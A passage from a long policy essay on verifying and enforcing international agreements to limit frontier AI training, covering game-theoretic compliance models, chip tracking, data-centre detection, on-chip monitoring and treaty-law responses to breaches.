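Fear can still start a race that nobody wants. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will then go ahead. An agreement with verification is meant to lower the chance that China builds one, and if that chance fell below 10%, the same government would hold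 back.

The two models differ on one belief, whether a state that won the race alone would be better off than under mutual restraint. In Gan's formulas, a small change can be enough to move from one model to the other. For each outcome, Gan multiplies what a country would have if it survived by its chance of surviving, then subtracts the costs of development. Survival alone is worth 1, sole control of the technology adds 4, and an even share of control adds 2. Mutual restraint carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a cost of 0.2, so it is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A lone breakout carries a 20% risk and a cost of 0.8, so it is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

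If the risk of a lone breakout rises to 34%, breaking out is worth 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5, the same as restraint. Above 34%, no country would want to cheat on a partner that was keeping its word, and Gan's prisoner's dilemma becomes Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Nobody knows whether the true risk is closer to 20% or 34%, and Gan doesn't claim to. Two sensible governments could easily disagree about whether it is above 34%.

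That is a problem for the trust dilemma, because both governments have to believe in the danger and each has to know that the other does. If B's leaders dismiss the danger, as President Trump has, B will be tempted to cheat even if A is not, and A will race because it expects B to. Katzke and Futerman expect the danger to be the main reason states comply once political leaders understand it. They may be right, but they assume that states are well informed, which overlooks the possibility that a leader could understand the argument and still reject it.

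Their argument also doesn't extend to AI in general, as they acknowledge. Winning a contest for better drones or hacking tools wouldn't let one state dominate the others, and losing control of a drone wouldn't end a government. The prisoner's dilemma is probably the better model for a rule on ordinary military AI.

The danger of a race can also weaken the threat that deters cheating. Gan's model uses an AI takeoff scenario in which an all-out race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. If the follower cheated early in the pause, the leader would do better by staying paused than by joining such a race. A follower that knew this could cheat without fearing that the leader would respond by racing. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and in the model the leader's threat becomes believable after about six months. Until then, a reckless government could exploit a cautious one.

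### When restraint falls on one side

An agreement can restrain A more than B even if both make identical promises. Suppose A is an open society, where a new data centre needs permits, lenders and a power contract, and its engineers can talk to journalists or members of parliament. B can learn a good deal about A's compliance by reading the news. If B controls its press and courts, A learns much less about B, although B can't easily hide a large building from satellites. In the repeated game, A might be able to cheat for only one period before B noticed, while B could cheat for seven before A noticed. With the payoffs used above, A would keep the rule and B would break it, even though their preferences are identical.

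C, the non-party, has an easier choice because it can benefit from the agreement without accepting any limits. It gains if A and B make AI safer, and it faces less competition for chips, engineers and customers while their companies hold back. C's progress can also weaken the agreement. If each year there is some chance that C will get so far ahead that the agreement no longer matters, A and B should give less weight to the future benefits of restraint. In the basic example, with no lasting lead to be won, the weight they give the next year falls from 0.9 to 0.9 times the chance that C has not broken away. Once C's chance of breaking away passes about 21% a year, the condition fails and both parties do better by cheating, even if they trust each other as much as before.

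A government may also break a rule it means to keep, because it cannot make others follow it. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, contrast a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere with a limit on sulphur dioxide. Only governments test nuclear weapons, so a government can comply with the ban by not testing. A limit on sulphur dioxide is aimed at power stations and drivers, so the government has to pass laws, write detailed regulations, hire inspectors and take offenders to court. Even rich states can struggle with that.

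A cap on AI training would mostly restrict companies, because they do most of the training. A company that is losing customers might split a large run across several sites or rent computers abroad. A provincial government that values the company's jobs and prestige might help it look compliant. A military or intelligence agency could run a project that the country's leaders know very little about. A rival state may be unable to tell whether the government ordered a forbidden run, tolerated it or never heard of it.

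#### The case that restraint hands over the lead

Opponents of AI arms control combine several of these worries. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that a treaty would bind the United States but not China, because American courts and agencies would enforce the rules against American companies while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not obey them. They believe that China favours arms control partly because it intends to cheat and partly because it is behind, and would gain ground by secretly speeding up while the United States slowed down.

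Like Vaynman and Volpe, they think AI is poorly suited to arms control, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They argue that under a treaty, the United States would make real concessions in exchange for a promise it could neither check nor enforce. Instead, they want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent.

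This is a serious argument if China would cheat and could do so successfully, but Dodge and Hochberg mostly assert China's intentions. Being behind doesn't by itself make a cap attractive to China, since a cap that everyone obeyed could preserve the American lead. China is behind because it lacks chips, and that shortage would also make large-scale cheating harder. The export controls Dodge and Hochberg recommend could therefore support an agreement as well as replace one.

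The rule of law only partly ensures that the United States complies with treaties. Chayes and Chayes recall that the Reagan administration wanted to develop space-based missile defences, but a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted testing them. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against intricate rules and concluded that the tests were lawful. But the rules were classified, and no Soviet lawyer had seen or approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted similar Soviet tests. The lawyers did constrain the American programme, but they also helped it go as far as the treaty's text could be made to allow.

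#### Limits that pay whatever rivals do

The usual reply to Dodge and Hochberg is that a state may benefit from some limits even if no other state adopts them. A government that thinks it might lose control of a system has a selfish reason not to build it yet. Similarly, a government has reason to keep people in charge of nuclear launches because few leaders want to give up that power. It is harder to say whether the leading state in AI can accept the risks of slowing down while its rival keeps going.

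In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left. When the leader stops, the follower therefore closes the gap quickly at first and then more slowly, because there is less and less left to learn from the leader.

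If u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops, the time to catch up is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times the original lead. With u at about 3.9, this is twice the lead, so a follower six months behind would need 12 months. Gan assumes both periods, taking them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. For both to hold in the model, the follower must get about 80% of its progress from the leader. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months. How long a leader can safely pause therefore depends heavily on how much its rival is copying, and distillation gives some reason to think that Chinese companies copy a good deal.

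If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and its researchers work on safety instead, the modelled risk of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If the follower pauses too, the risk is 27%. This suggests that the leader could get nearly all the benefit of a one-year agreement by pausing alone. But the result assumes that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by stopping the other's project. When both countries pause for two years, the risk is 7% under that assumption and 79% if the other country carries on. A leader that paused alone for more than a year would also lose its lead.

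Badly timed restraint can raise the risk of catastrophe. One domestic rule in the model slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. Another makes its researchers use AI models from several months earlier. If the leader had no rival, these rules would lower its risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. With a rival racing it, they raise the global risk from 80% to 97% and 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly at the end, when AI is most capable, so they let a less careful rival catch up at the most dangerous time.

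Better security is a safer choice. If the leader halves the rate at which the follower learns from it, the follower needs 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. The leader can then pause for longer, and the modelled risk falls from 29% to 18%. It therefore looks worthwhile for a country to require its own companies to guard their AI models and research more closely, even if no rival does the same, although the modelling leaves out the cost of such a rule. Dodge and Hochberg could accept this rule without accepting any treaty.

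### Do states usually keep their agreements?

The calculations so far treat a government as a single decision-maker that keeps asking whether it would gain by cheating. Chayes and Chayes doubt that governments work like this. Reconsidering every commitment takes time that officials don't have, so ministries tend to follow a rule once it exists, and anyone who wants to break it has to win the argument. Years of negotiation also shape a treaty to suit the states it will bind. And governments feel some obligation to keep their word, or they wouldn't take such care over what they sign.

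Chayes and Chayes think that when states depart from a treaty, they have seldom decided to violate it. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to comply, or the changes it promised take longer than expected. They give several examples of states exploiting ambiguity. The treaty restricting missile defences required the Soviet Union to put its early-warning radars "on the periphery" of its territory, but didn't define how near the border that was. The Soviet Union built some radars up to 400 kilometres inside the border, and the United States did nothing. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres inside, which was a much clearer breach. The United States put opaque shelters over its missile silos during building work, although it had agreed not to hide them deliberately. On this view, better definitions, outside help and regular discussion will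 usually achieve more than punishment.

Chayes and Chayes present their view as a useful starting assumption and admit that nobody can prove how often states comply. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that a good compliance record, even if someone could measure it, may show little, because a government that expects trouble with a demanding treaty can sign an easy one. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music lessons have done any harm. She counts few mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, and concludes that orchestras don't need to rehearse. She doesn't notice that the orchestras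 with less rehearsal time have switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties can bring more benefits, but they also increase the gain from cheating, so they need stronger punishment. In a trade example, two states would each impose 100% tariffs without an agreement. The threat to stop cooperating for two periods if the other state cheats is enough to support a 5% tariff cut, but even the threat to stop forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

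The history of arms control gives them some support. SALT II, an American-Soviet treaty of 1979, reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%, which fitted what both sides already planned to build. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s was much more ambitious, and states cheated on it deliberately, not because its wording was ambiguous. Japan and Italy built cruisers 20% larger than they announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

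Downs and colleagues have a harder time explaining the later treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic arsenals, which were deep but made little provision for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have built without the treaties. That is reasonable, but it makes their theory difficult to refute, because they can always say that a deep treaty that lasted without threats was shallower than it looked.

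For AI, each side of this dispute is more useful at a different stage. Early quarrels over a training cap would probably resemble those that Chayes and Chayes describe, with A and B arguing about whether three successive stages count as one run, or whether B's government should have known what a company was doing. Treating every such case as cheating would make restraint less valuable. If, in the repeated game, there is a 5% chance each year that A mistakes something innocent for a breach and starts racing forever, the value of restraint falls from 30 to about 24, which halves its advantage over cheating. Consultation before punishment could prevent much of that loss.

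The agreement would then get harder to keep, because a fixed cap restricts companies more each year. A limit set just above the largest current training run would not restrict them on the day it took effect. If they would otherwise have quadrupled the size of their runs each year, it would hold them to a quarter of their planned size after one year and a sixty-fourth after three. Perfect compliance in the first year would therefore be weak evidence of how A and B would behave in the third.

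## Could cheating on AI rules be detected in time?

Finding a secret AI project helps only if there is still time to stop it or make up for it. For A to be safe from cheating by B, the following has to hold:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

A's response time includes confirming what it has found, deciding what to do and waiting for its measures to take effect. B's breakout time runs from its first forbidden step until it has a model it can use.

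### A worked example

Suppose the cap is again 10^26 operations and B secretly tries to train a model using five times the cap. The table measures chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. All the figures are assumptions except the training time, which is calculated from the others.

| Item | Assumption | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
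| Hidden chips | 100,000 H100-equivalents, already in B's hands | Invented |
| Size of the run | 5 × 10^26 operations | Roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 |
| Speed of each chip | 4 × 10^14 operations per second | An H100 can do about 10^15, and B uses 40% of that |
| Building the site | 6 months | A guess, slower than the four-month record because of secrecy |
| Training | 145 days | Calculated |
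| Final training and tests | 1 month | A guess |
| A's chance of noticing | 15% each month, from the start | A guess |
| A's response | 4 months | A guess: two to confirm the facts, two for measures to work |

B's chips together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so the run takes 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or 145 days. The whole project takes about 12 months. A needs four of those months to respond, so it has to detect the project within the first eight. Its chance of doing so is 1 − 0.85^8, or about 73%.

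If B already has a suitable building, the project takes only six months. A needs four months to respond, so it has to notice within two. Its chance of doing so falls to 28%, below the 32% needed to deter cheating under Gan's illustrative payoffs. A could improve its satellites, but it could also prepare its response in advance. Cutting the response time to two months would raise the chance of noticing in time to 48%.

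A may have more time to respond than this calculation assumes, because B may need many more months to turn a finished model into better weapons or faster research. But the 15% monthly chance of noticing is only a guess, and whether it is realistic depends on what inspectors can see.

### The "dead zone" argument

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because they expect any useful inspection to expose too many secrets.

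Their argument depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely a country uses that technology. A warship looks different from a ferry, so a state can check a limit on warships from a distance. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart by sight, but the technology has few uses, so an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft. This helps explain why states let inspectors in.

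AI is difficult in both respects. Software that plans deliveries can also coordinate drones, and armies and companies are adopting AI in nearly everything they do. To find out how B uses a model, inspectors might need to see its code, its training data and the military systems that rely on it. They could then learn B's trade secrets and the weak points of its defences. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think it is a mistake to propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

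The usual reply is that a rule can apply whatever the AI is for. A cap on training covers military and civilian models alike, so inspectors only need to know how much computing took place. Training on the scale restricted by such a cap requires tens of thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and cooling equipment. Only a few companies can make the chips.

This answers much of the argument, but B's armed forces have data centres too. If the cap exempted them, B could train an oversized model there. If it covered them, B would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most secret buildings, or accept devices that monitor those buildings.

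Vaynman and Volpe also set conditions for the cartel they prefer to a treaty. Any secret advantage must be short-lived and too small to eliminate a rival. They think AI meets these conditions because they expect the leading powers to stay close in capability and breakthroughs to become public quickly. If they are wrong, their cartel would have the same trouble with cheating as a treaty.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

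Chip accounting starts with each state declaring its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors visit the sites to count the chips, then follow every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Finally, they compare the manufacturers' production and sales records with the chips they have found, and any missing chips have to be explained.

The supply chain makes this practical. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today. As a last resort, governments could halt production at the few factories that exist.

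Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI used public sources, and governments could find out more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The missing 1.5% would still be about 300,000 chips, three times as many as B uses in the example.

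Searching satellite photographs for data centres is a second way to detect cheating. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so it needs large cooling equipment. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers stands out. In a trial that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

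Satellites alone can't show that a site is illegal. Suppose A watches 1,000 large sites, one of which breaks the rule, and A's analysts flag a guilty site 95% of the time and an innocent one 2% of the time. They will raise about 20 false alarms, so a flagged site has less than a 5% chance of being guilty. A would then need a quick way to look inside, such as a short-notice inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its parties the right to demand such inspections and doesn't allow refusal, but no party has ever demanded one.

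### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether B is training a forbidden model on them or only serving customers. One approach is to account for how the chips' time is used. At the speed assumed above, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 438 million chip-hours available each year. If inspectors can account for more than 84% of those hours, too few are left for a run above the cap.

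The standard gets stricter as the number of chips grows. A country with a million chips has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, and 69 million is 0.8% of that. If the country could combine the unexplained hours from all its sites, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the total.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could test a declaration. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors select parts of the register, re-run that work on other computers and compare the results. To protect B's secrets, the re-run must happen in a data centre that both A and B trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

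A simpler method is to limit the connections between chips. Chips have to exchange far more data in large training runs than when answering users' questions. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still serve customers but would be inefficient for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology, although someone would have to guard the cables.

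#### On-chip mechanisms

Chips can also produce evidence about themselves. A chip with secure boot starts only if its software carries a valid digital signature, so inspectors know which software it is running. The software records what the chip does, and the chip signs the record with its built-in secret key. Inspectors check the signature and compare the record with B's declaration.

The same key can help show where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places narrow down the location. This evidence is reliable only if the key is well protected, and Scher and Thiergart regard protecting it as the main security problem.

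A more ambitious design puts a separate security processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and check them against the declared work without showing them to a foreign inspector. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The same hardware could also enforce the rules by automatically blocking forbidden work.

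One state has little reason to trust a device that another designed. In *Part III* of a series on such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest using two processors, one built by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither side could then exploit a hidden flaw in its own processor without the other noticing. The processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trust.

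Factories also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If someone had secretly altered 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. For 5,000 altered devices, it would be above 99%. Random checks therefore work well against large-scale cheating, but they could easily miss a handful of altered devices. That would be too few for a giant training run but might be enough to steal a model.

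### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A secret project needs engineers, builders and managers, and any of them might talk. If it employs 160 people, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance every month of telling a foreign government, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^160, or about 15% a month, the same as the guess in the worked example. B would choose people for their loyalty and watch them closely, so the real chance might be much lower.

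Rewards and protection could encourage more insiders to report cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For someone in an authoritarian state, asylum for the whole family may matter more than money. Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to interview staff at chemical plants. Lie detectors would help only modestly, since scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening people.

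National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and follow payments for chips without the permission of the country they are monitoring. American-Soviet arms treaties protected part of this work by barring each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it knows about a breach, which makes it hard to convince other countries. Agencies can also miss a lot, as Western agencies did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

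### How ready are these methods?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these methods into six layers. The layers are largely independent, so a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. Satellite images and public records would supplement them.

| Layer | What it offers | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The closest view of what each chip does | Common in some forms, but probably not secure against states | Rivals may not trust the maker, and old chips may need replacing |
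| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Needs development | No proven way to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check that the declared work adds up to the total | Needs development | Requires trusted computers for re-running work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from insiders on any kind of breach | Could start soon | Depends on how many insiders there are and how loyal they are |
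| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other state's consent | Already in use | Outsiders find it hard to check |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of the solutions are still theoretical. They think states could probably get around the three technical layers until there has been substantial research and testing. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart similarly found that most of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of development, but that inspectors with enough physical access could do much of the same work immediately. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the AI Futures Project's monitoring technology is one to two years away. Cost is a smaller obstacle. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the project's plan, the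 first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Some of this technology reached the prototype stage in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot by its publisher, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, which is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia chips so that it can recompute their work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including failures. The paper reports no results from either project, and both companies have an interest in the technology's success. A rack holds dozens of chips, so even a successful pilot would not show that the method works in a data centre with 50,000.

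*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests how much better prototypes may need to become. It sets several standards for confirming that chips are only serving finished models, and meeting any one is enough. One standard is to account for more than 95% of the chips' computation. The paper's author knew of no prototype that met any of the standards.

#### Inspectors instead of new technology

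AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could start inspections now, with American and Chinese inspectors working inside each other's leading AI companies, reading internal messages and code, and monitoring what the computers are doing. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keep logs of experiments, so they would mainly have to share these records. An inspector who can read the researchers' plans could find a forbidden project much sooner than one who only measures electricity use.

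This would give up the secrecy that Vaynman and Volpe think states will insist on. AI Frontiers replies that the companies' secrets already leak through departing staff, spies and cyberattacks, so inspection would change little. That seems to understate the effect of inspection, because inspectors who brought home useful research would help their country catch up, which in Gan's model shortens how long the leader can safely pause. The argument is also weaker for military laboratories than for commercial companies. But a government that feared losing control of AI might decide that the loss of secrecy was worth it, especially if the alternative was waiting two years for better devices.

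### What would remain hard to see?

Better algorithms can make AI more capable without more compute. Scher cites research into the improvements that went into two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and nobody could reliably find every cluster of that size. Some of the most valuable improvements show their benefits only at large scale, so a secret research group would eventually need more chips, but it could make a good deal of progress first.

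If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year (again an illustrative figure), then after two years B would need only a ninth as many operations to match the model in the worked example. It could do that in about five months with 10,000 chips instead of 100,000. Its breakout time would be about the same, but the site would shrink from about 100 megawatts to 10, which is close to the smallest size that satellites reliably find.

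Governments could respond by lowering the cap, but a cheater could then exceed it with a smaller site. Strict caps in published proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table shows how long a run of each size would take at the chip speed assumed earlier.

| Site | How visible it is | 10^24 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, 100 megawatts | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months |
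| 10,000 chips, 10 megawatts | Usually visible unless someone hides it | 3 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 chips, 1 megawatt | Resembles many ordinary buildings | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |

If training runs are capped at 10^26 FLOP, inspectors can mostly ignore sites with 1,000 chips, because a forbidden run there would take eight years. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would require them to look for sites of that size too, and there may be thousands. If developers become better at training one model across many sites, several small data centres could also do the work of a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of declared sites does.

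A ban on certain research could slow the improvement in algorithms, but inspectors would have to watch people as well as machines. Scher lists 28 ways to do this, including software that scans a company's code for forbidden work and permanent inspectors like those at every American nuclear power plant. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is few enough to monitor. That small number will help less if AI systems take over the research, because anyone can copy a program and a small one can run on ordinary computers, although monitoring a program raises fewer objections than monitoring a person.

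Military use of a permitted model is even harder to detect. If B is allowed to run a model for its postal service, it may be able to run the same model for its air force, and the chips would look equally busy. The watermarks that Vaynman and Volpe propose for military AI would help honest states reassure each other, but a missing watermark would prove little about a state that wanted to deceive.

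### Which rules are easiest to verify?

The proposals for AI agreements include very different kinds of rule, and the same inspectors would do much better with some than with others.

| Rule | What inspectors have to find out | Where they can look | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | How many operations went into a model | Chips, power use, logs | Small or hidden sites |
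| Ban on a capability | What a model can do | Tests of the model itself | Tests may miss an ability |
| Duty of human involvement | Whether a person really made the decision | Procedures, staffing, records | Judgement leaves little evidence |

A compute cap is the easiest of these to verify, because it sets a numerical limit and large runs need large sites. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could prove a model stayed under the limit without showing that the limit makes anyone safer.

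A ban on a capability is closer to what governments fear. They might forbid any model that can carry out a major cyberattack on its own. Scher and Thiergart explain that inspectors would have to confirm that they had received the right model, test it without exposing either side's secrets, and know that the tests were good enough. Special hardware can run tests that both sides have approved while keeping the model hidden, but current chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. The science of testing is also immature, and a model that fails a test today might pass it next month with better instructions or tools. B might break the rule by accident, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Inspectors could use a compute cap to identify which models to test, so the two rules would work better together.

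The duty to keep humans involved, as in the Shenzhen understanding, is the hardest to verify. An army's records might show that an officer pressed a button before every strike, but not whether the officer considered the decision. The army also holds those records itself, and in peacetime there may be no strikes to record.

Inspectors could look for arrangements that make real human control impossible. If ten officers supervise 500 drones, and each drone sends a request to attack every ten minutes, each officer has an average of 12 seconds per decision. Inspectors could check a limit on the number of drones per officer more easily than a general promise to involve humans, especially during exercises. But B could abandon that limit on the first day of a war, and A might learn of it only from the speed of the attacks.

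## What can be done once a violation is found or a party leaves?

Suppose A does find B's hidden data centre in time. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that governments had thought too little about what to do next. The United States and the Soviet Union were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the debate was about whether instruments and inspectors could detect secret tests. Iklé pointed out that the risk of discovery deters a government only if it expects the victim's reaction to outweigh what it gains by cheating.

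A, the victim, has to believe the evidence, agree on a response and accept the consequences, and it could fail at any of these. Its evidence might be a photograph of cooling towers and the word of an informant it can't name, while B says the building is a cold store for vaccines. A's leaders signed the agreement and would rather not admit that it has failed, so they have a motive to believe B. A's allies may oppose a response because they sell a great deal to B. And if A responds by racing again, it faces the dangers that led it to sign.

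Doubts about the response weaken deterrence as much as poor detection does. In Gan's model, cheating is no longer worthwhile for state B once the victim, state A, has a 32% chance of discovering it in time, but only if A always acts on what it finds. If B thinks A will act half the time, the chance of discovery has to be 64%. In the worked example with 100,000 hidden chips, A had a 73% chance of noticing in time, so deterring B would require B to believe that A was at least 44% likely to act.

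### What the law allows

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state end a two-state treaty, or suspend all or part of it, if the other party commits a material breach. A material breach is either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Because the second test depends on the importance of the provision rather than the size of the violation, one training run slightly above a treaty's cap could qualify.

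In a treaty with many parties, the others can end it over a breach only if they all agree. A state especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend its own obligations altogether if the breach radically changes the position of every other party. Disarmament treaties are the standard example of this, and an AI cap would probably count too.

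A state can leave even if nobody has broken the rules, under Articles 54 (consent), 56 (implied right to withdraw) and 62 (changed circumstances). A state withdrawing under Article 56 must give at least 12 months' notice. Under Article 65, a state that relies on a breach normally has to wait three months for objections, unless the matter is especially urgent. A would surely claim urgency, since B's secret run takes less than five months.

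The convention provides no judge who can quickly decide whether B has broken the cap. If B sincerely believes that three successive stages count as three runs, it will see A's suspension as the first real breach. Finke notes that Russia alleged American non-compliance when it suspended New START. The convention doesn't apply to the Shenzhen understanding because that isn't a treaty, and either leader could drop it at any time.

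Fully suspending a training cap would also start the race the cap was meant to prevent. The complying state therefore needs ways to hurt the violator without ending the agreement.

### Responses from mild to severe

#### Consultation

The mildest response is to ask B for an explanation. This works well for accidents and disputes over wording, and it gives a government the chance to stop a company whose actions it didn't know about. If B did break the rule and wants to repair the damage, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that it could accept more intrusive inspections for a while. If B is cheating deliberately, consultation mainly gives it time to continue its training run.

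#### Proportionate suspension

A could instead suspend only as much of the agreement as B has broken. If B trained a model at five times the cap, A might allow its own companies one run of the same size and keep every other restriction. The punishment can also be temporary. In the earlier repeated game, B gained 3.8 in total from two hidden years of cheating. Each year of mutual racing lowers B's payoff by 2 compared with mutual restraint, before discounting. After discounting, two years of racing following discovery would lower it by about 3.1 and three years by about 4.4, so a threat to race for three years and then restore the cap is enough to deter B.

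A limited threat like this is easier to believe than a threat of permanent collapse. But it works only if B's head start is temporary and three years of racing don't end in disaster. A also has to judge what response is proportionate, and the number of operations is a poor guide if B's model uses a new method that makes it far more capable than its size suggests. If each side thinks the other's response was excessive, a series of small suspensions could end the agreement just as a large one could.

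#### Sanctions

Economic sanctions are most useful against a state that depends on others for chips, chipmaking machines or export markets. But they work slowly, and a violator that already had 100,000 chips could finish its training run long before a trade ban hurt its economy. Sanctions also hurt the economies of the states that impose them, which is why coalitions tend to weaken.

American export controls already restrict China's supply of advanced chips, so the United States has partly used up the threat of withholding them. An agreement that relaxed the controls would give China more computing power, but it would also give the United States something to take away. Sanctions can hasten a collapse if they continue whatever the violator does, because the violator then gains nothing by complying again.

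#### Automatic return of penalties

Governments often fail to agree on a penalty after a breach, so some agreements set one in advance. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a member friendly to Iran couldn't block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025 and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

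An AI agreement could apply the same idea to chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses chips whose operating rules expire unless the parties sign a renewal. If they refused to sign, a violator would lose full use of its chips without anyone having to organise a punishment. But any state that could block a renewal could also threaten to disable everyone else's chips. The paper considers letting expired chips fall back to a basic set of permitted uses, which would make such threats less damaging but would be technically difficult.

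Automatic penalties deter best when a breach is easy to establish, as with a missing shipment of chips. They are dangerous when the facts are unclear, because a single accusation can bring back every penalty at once and leave the accusers with little to threaten except force.

### A draft treaty that provides for force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, expects that superintelligence (in the researchers' sense, not the Trump administration's) would cause human extinction if built with anything like current methods. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first two members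 of its Executive Council.

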